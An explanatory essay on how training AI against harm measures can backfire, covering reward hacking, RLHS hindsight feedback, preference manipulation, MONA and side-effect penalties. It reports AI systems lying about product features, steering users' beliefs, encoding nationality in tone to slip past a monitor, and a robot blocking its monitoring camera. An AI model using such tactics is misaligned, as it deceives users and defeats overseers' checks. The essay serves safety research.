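*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a published failure. It compares two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro that tried to change people's minds, in experiments with 10,101 people. One version was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The other had the same goal but was not told to use those tactics, and was told not to deceive. In conversations about public policy, an automated judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Both versions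 changed people's beliefs more than written information did, but their effects did not differ significantly.

The judge's score therefore did not predict which version would influence people more. The score may still be useful, since Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as wrong even when it fails. The manipulative version had a larger effect on some beliefs about finance and health, but the researchers had not used the judge on those conversations. They also measured beliefs right after the conversation, so even a correct ranking would not have shown that the score predicts delayed harm.

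## Training an AI against a harm measure

A poor harm measure can misinform the researchers who read it, but training an AI system on that measure also changes how the system behaves. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many replies, a person or program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. If lower harm scores earn higher rewards, training favours any behaviour that lowers the score, whether or not it reduces the harm. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

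### An example with two periods

Suppose friends have invited the student with the AI companion to dinner, but the student would rather stay in and chat. The companion can respond in three ways:

- **A:** It encourages the student to go. The student is slightly disappointed, and nothing bad follows.
- **B:** It chats pleasantly all evening. Over the next few months, the friends stop calling.
- **C:** It chats all evening and also argues that the friends were never worth the trouble. The argument is a little unpleasant and the friends stop calling, but the student later reports no harm.

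| Action | Harm now | Harm later | Short-horizon score | Long-horizon score from self-reports | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

Training on the short-horizon score produces B. Training on the long-horizon score produces C, which is the worst of the three. (Anyone who thinks a contented student has lost nothing can suppose instead that the student still feels lonely but has stopped calling it that.)

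The long-horizon score could have looked nearly perfect in a validation study done before training. Suppose the untrained companion chooses A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%. Its average harm is 0.19 and its average score is 0.18. The two are close only because the companion rarely chooses C, the option whose harm the score underestimates. After training, the companion always chooses C, so the score falls to 0.05 while the true harm rises to 1.05.

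### Showing raters the consequences

Many chatbots learn through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare replies and training favours the kind they prefer. These raters usually judge a reply before anyone has acted on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when raters see simulated consequences before judging.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing among three products, such as televisions. The customer needs one feature, such as 8K resolution, and may also want the lowest price. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features. A customer who buys nothing gets a *true utility* of 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature gets −1. For a suitable product, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product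 gives a utility of 1.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and chose which of two shops had given better service. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train the chatbot, a much smaller model called Llama-2-7B.

| When the simulated customer gave feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation and decision | 0.97 | −0.71 |
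| After learning the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they needed. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell.

Showing the outcome first undid most of this damage. A utility of 0.18 is still only slightly better than buying nothing, although the best possible average was below 1 because some customers had no suitable product.

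In a study with 200 real people, participants rated two versions of another small model almost equally at the end of the conversation, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the version trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the other. Once buyers learned whether their product had the required feature, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second. Ratings at the end of the conversation would not have shown which version misled people.

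### Why hindsight helps, and where it stops

A customer who rates a conversation immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot influences that prediction. Let *b* be the probability that the customer gives to a television having 8K resolution. If it is also the cheapest option, the expected utility of buying it is

*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × (−1) = 2*b* − 1.

Suppose the television doesn't have 8K. An honest answer makes *b* = 0, so the customer leaves with a utility of 0. A lie makes *b* = 1, and the customer buys the television expecting a utility of 1. Immediate feedback therefore rewards the lie. If the customer learns that the television lacks 8K before giving feedback, the lie earns −1 and honesty earns 0.

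Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator can help, as long as its predictions don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Training then doesn't reward the chatbot for trying to distort those predictions. When the researchers used the small chatbot's own model as the simulator, utility was still positive, at 0.12. But a chatbot can still exploit errors it didn't cause. If the simulator wrongly assumes that all cheap televisions have 8K, training will reward the chatbot for recommending them.

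Simulation also can't penalise harms that it leaves out. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only a suitable model at $950, although there was another at $770. The customer would have learned that the dishwasher had adjustable racks, but not that they had overpaid by $180.

The method is harder to apply to slow harms. A simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution. Simulating the student's loneliness in spring would require knowing how companions affect friendships, which researchers are still trying to find out. If the simulation wrongly showed companions always relieving loneliness, training would reward the behaviour that isolates the student.

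Liang and colleagues prove that, in their model, feedback approaches the ideal as raters see further into the future. The proof relies on *discounting*, which gives later outcomes less weight. At a discount of 1% a day, a harm a year away counts about a fortieth as much as the same harm today. The remaining error is small partly because discounting gives delayed harm so little weight.

The analysis also assumes that the customer's preferences stay fixed. That is reasonable for someone buying a dishwasher, but it rules out action C, in which the companion changes how the student judges the outcome.

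### Rewarding a change in the user

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with an imaginary user called Bob. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would rate the first one he sees at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Showing him none scores 0, so a system that looks one step ahead won't show him any. Over three steps, converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system trained on that horizon will convert him.

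They prove a more general version for a simplified setting in which a person can change once and never change back. If the changed person would give higher average ratings in the long run than the system could ever get from the original person, then over a long enough horizon the system gets higher ratings overall by changing the person.

A short horizon doesn't remove every incentive to influence people. Clickbait gets a click in a single step, and users stop trusting the recommendations only later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Lengthening the horizon can therefore discourage clickbait by capturing this loss of trust, but it can also reward the system for influence that takes longer to work.

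Training against a short-horizon measure gives a system little reason to put effort into changing people, but it leaves delayed harm unpenalised. Lengthening the horizon penalises the delayed harm that people report, but also rewards the system for changing what they report.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, which differ in which version of the person judges the system, and find problems with all of them. Judging by the person's original preferences may let a therapy chatbot go on encouraging unhealthy beliefs that the client would otherwise have outgrown. Judging by the final preferences lets a system do anything that the person ends up approving of. A stricter rule allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would prefer to having no system at all, but in Bob's case the only behaviour that passes is doing nothing.

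These are toy examples, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. An objective that fails for Bob might still work well for a tutor whose pupils mostly want to learn.

### When short-sighted training is not short-sighted

Even a developer who chooses a short horizon may not get a short-sighted system. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. Short-horizon training normally keeps the system from learning the second method, because the benefit arrives too late to affect the reward.

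The researchers tested this with a simple game in which a learner that cooperates loses 0.5 points now but gains 1 point at the next step. Learners trained only on the current step's reward almost never cooperated. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, learners often began to cooperate, although the reward still covered only the current step, because those that happened to cooperate did better and were copied more often.

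In a simulated news service, the same procedure made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation assumed that recommendations change people's interests, so it gives no evidence of how easily real readers' interests change. A company might follow a similar procedure by training each version of an assistant on a short-horizon score, then keeping the version whose users report the least loneliness after three months. If repeated often enough, this selection could favour action C even though no single training run did.

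Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the effect by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments benefited another. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

### Far-sighted approval without observed outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to penalise delayed harm without using a long training horizon. Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows:

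*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast, made without seeing what happens next:

*r*₁ + *a*₁.

Here *r*₁ is the immediate reward and *a*₁ is how much the overseer expects the action to help or harm later. In the two-period example, an overseer who foresees the lost friendships gives B and C a forecast of −1, and training produces A. The companion gains nothing by changing the student's later report, because that report isn't part of the reward. But if the overseer doesn't foresee the loss, training produces B, just as training on the short-horizon score would.

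One experiment used simulated loan applications. A model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewritten applications. It described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on the tone. The monitor almost never caught this. With MONA, the model received the same feedback, but the reward for the final decision no longer affected how it learned to rewrite applications. It stopped using nationality and scored about as well as is possible without it.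 *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced MONA's benefit in another of the original experiments, in which a simulated robot could block the camera that monitored it.

The source of the forecast was crucial. When Farquhar and colleagues generated the approval by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and then scoring the result, the model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. They concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out.

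Hindsight and MONA address different failures, so this need not contradict the shopping experiment, where seeing outcomes made the chatbot more honest. Hindsight helps when a single reply misleads the person who rates it, while MONA helps when a model takes one step to set up a later one. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't prevent flattery, which earns its reward immediately. They favour combining forecasts with other ways of catching misleading replies.

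Much depends on who makes the forecast. In the shopping experiment, the customer made it just after being misled by the chatbot. An overseer outside the conversation who could see the product list would be harder to fool. For a companion chatbot, the overseer could draw on earlier trials of warm and flattering chatbots. But the forecast would only be as good as those trials, and training would not penalise harms that nobody has studied.

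MONA can also prevent a model from learning good strategies that its overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough. They developed it for much more capable systems, in which people might not be able to detect reward hacking.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

Researchers trying to prevent accidental damage by robots had met a similar problem years earlier. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room gets no reward for walking around a vase instead of knocking it over. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for *side effects* from the reward, based on how far the world differs from a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that the obvious baselines create bad incentives.

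If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the robot may prevent changes it didn't cause. In one simulation, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. The robot may undo its own good work if the baseline is instead the world in which it never acted. Given a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, it took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted.

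A step-by-step baseline avoids both problems. After each action, it compares the world with how it would have been had the robot skipped only that action. But it misses delayed damage. Suppose a robot puts a vase on the belt, and the vase falls off the end two steps later:

| Step | Robot's action | Vase after this step | Vase if the robot had skipped only this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts the vase on the belt | Intact | Intact |
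| 2 | Walks away | Intact | Intact |
| 3 | Keeps walking | Broken | Broken |

The two right-hand columns never differ, so the robot receives no penalty for breaking the vase. At step 1 the damage hasn't happened yet, and by step 3 it is part of the baseline. A score that compares the student's mood before and after each reply can miss a lost friendship in the same way.

Krakovna and colleagues correct this by simulating the future after each action. They compare the future in which the robot takes the action and then does nothing with the future in which it does nothing at that step or afterward. The vase breaks only in the first, so the robot receives the penalty at step 1. The ideal per-reply score described earlier has the same structure, since it compares stopping after one reply with stopping after the next.

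It also has the same weakness, since it requires knowing what would happen next. The researchers had a perfect simulator because their world was a small grid. "Doing nothing" can also be a poor baseline. If a robot driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, and compared with that crash, spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. If silence would be disastrous for a user in crisis, a comparison with silence could make a careless reply look harmless.

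### Three uses for a long-run measure

A developer with a long-run measure, such as loneliness after three months, can train on it, use it only to check models before release, or keep it out of both training and release decisions.

The best argument for training on a harm measure is that leaving it out isn't neutral. Developers already train models on immediate approval, and in the logs of real conversations with Claude, riskier conversations received more approval than average. Developers who use the measure only as a check can reject a flattering model, but they can't use the check to teach it to behave better. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare a good assistant to a mentor or therapist, whom people trust partly because they will say unwelcome things. They want providers to offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing, which would reward outcomes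 such as less regret and steady progress towards a user's goals. Mitchell and colleagues also want long-term measures to guide training.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that delayed outcomes are hard to learn from. If the student is lonelier after 2,000 messages, the developer has one number for judging 2,000 replies. The developer could train on an early predictor instead, but a predictor can stop working once a team trains the assistant to score better on it. Anderson and colleagues also propose that users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, collaborator or coach, and that it explain its objections and let users overrule them. These safeguards protect people's choices, but training would still reward the assistant for changing what people report.

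Training an AI on a long-run measure is therefore easiest to defend when the AI can't easily change the result by persuading people. A supervised exam is a better target for an AI tutor than pupils' opinions of how much they learned, although the tutor might still teach only what the exam covers.

Using the measure only as a check before release puts much less pressure on it than training against it does. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. Suppose one candidate model in a thousand behaves like C. A company that checks ten candidates has about a 1% chance of encountering one. Training searches through far more possible behaviours and moves the model towards whatever scores well.

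The advantage shrinks if the company keeps revising the model until it passes. After 700 candidates, there is about a 50% chance that at least one was like C, and the check would rank that model highly. The company can limit this risk by setting the number of attempts in advance and using new participants each time. A three-month check also delays each release by three months, so companies may use it only for major changes.

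Without **a separate measure that nobody optimises**, a developer has no way to discover that the target no longer tracks the harm. In the shopping experiment, that measure was true utility. Nobody trained the chatbot on it, and it showed the damage that rising satisfaction hid. For the companion, it might be how often students see their friends, as reported by the friends. This would expose action C, because the companion never talks to the friends.

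A separate measure doesn't prevent harm by itself, and it may reveal a problem only after millions of people have used the product. It also becomes less separate each time the developer acts on it. If the developer withdraws every version that scores badly, the measure becomes another release check. An outside body could slow this down by keeping the exact questions secret, changing them from year to year, and reporting only whether the harm has crossed a limit set in advance. The developer would then learn that something was wrong, but would have to find the cause by other means.
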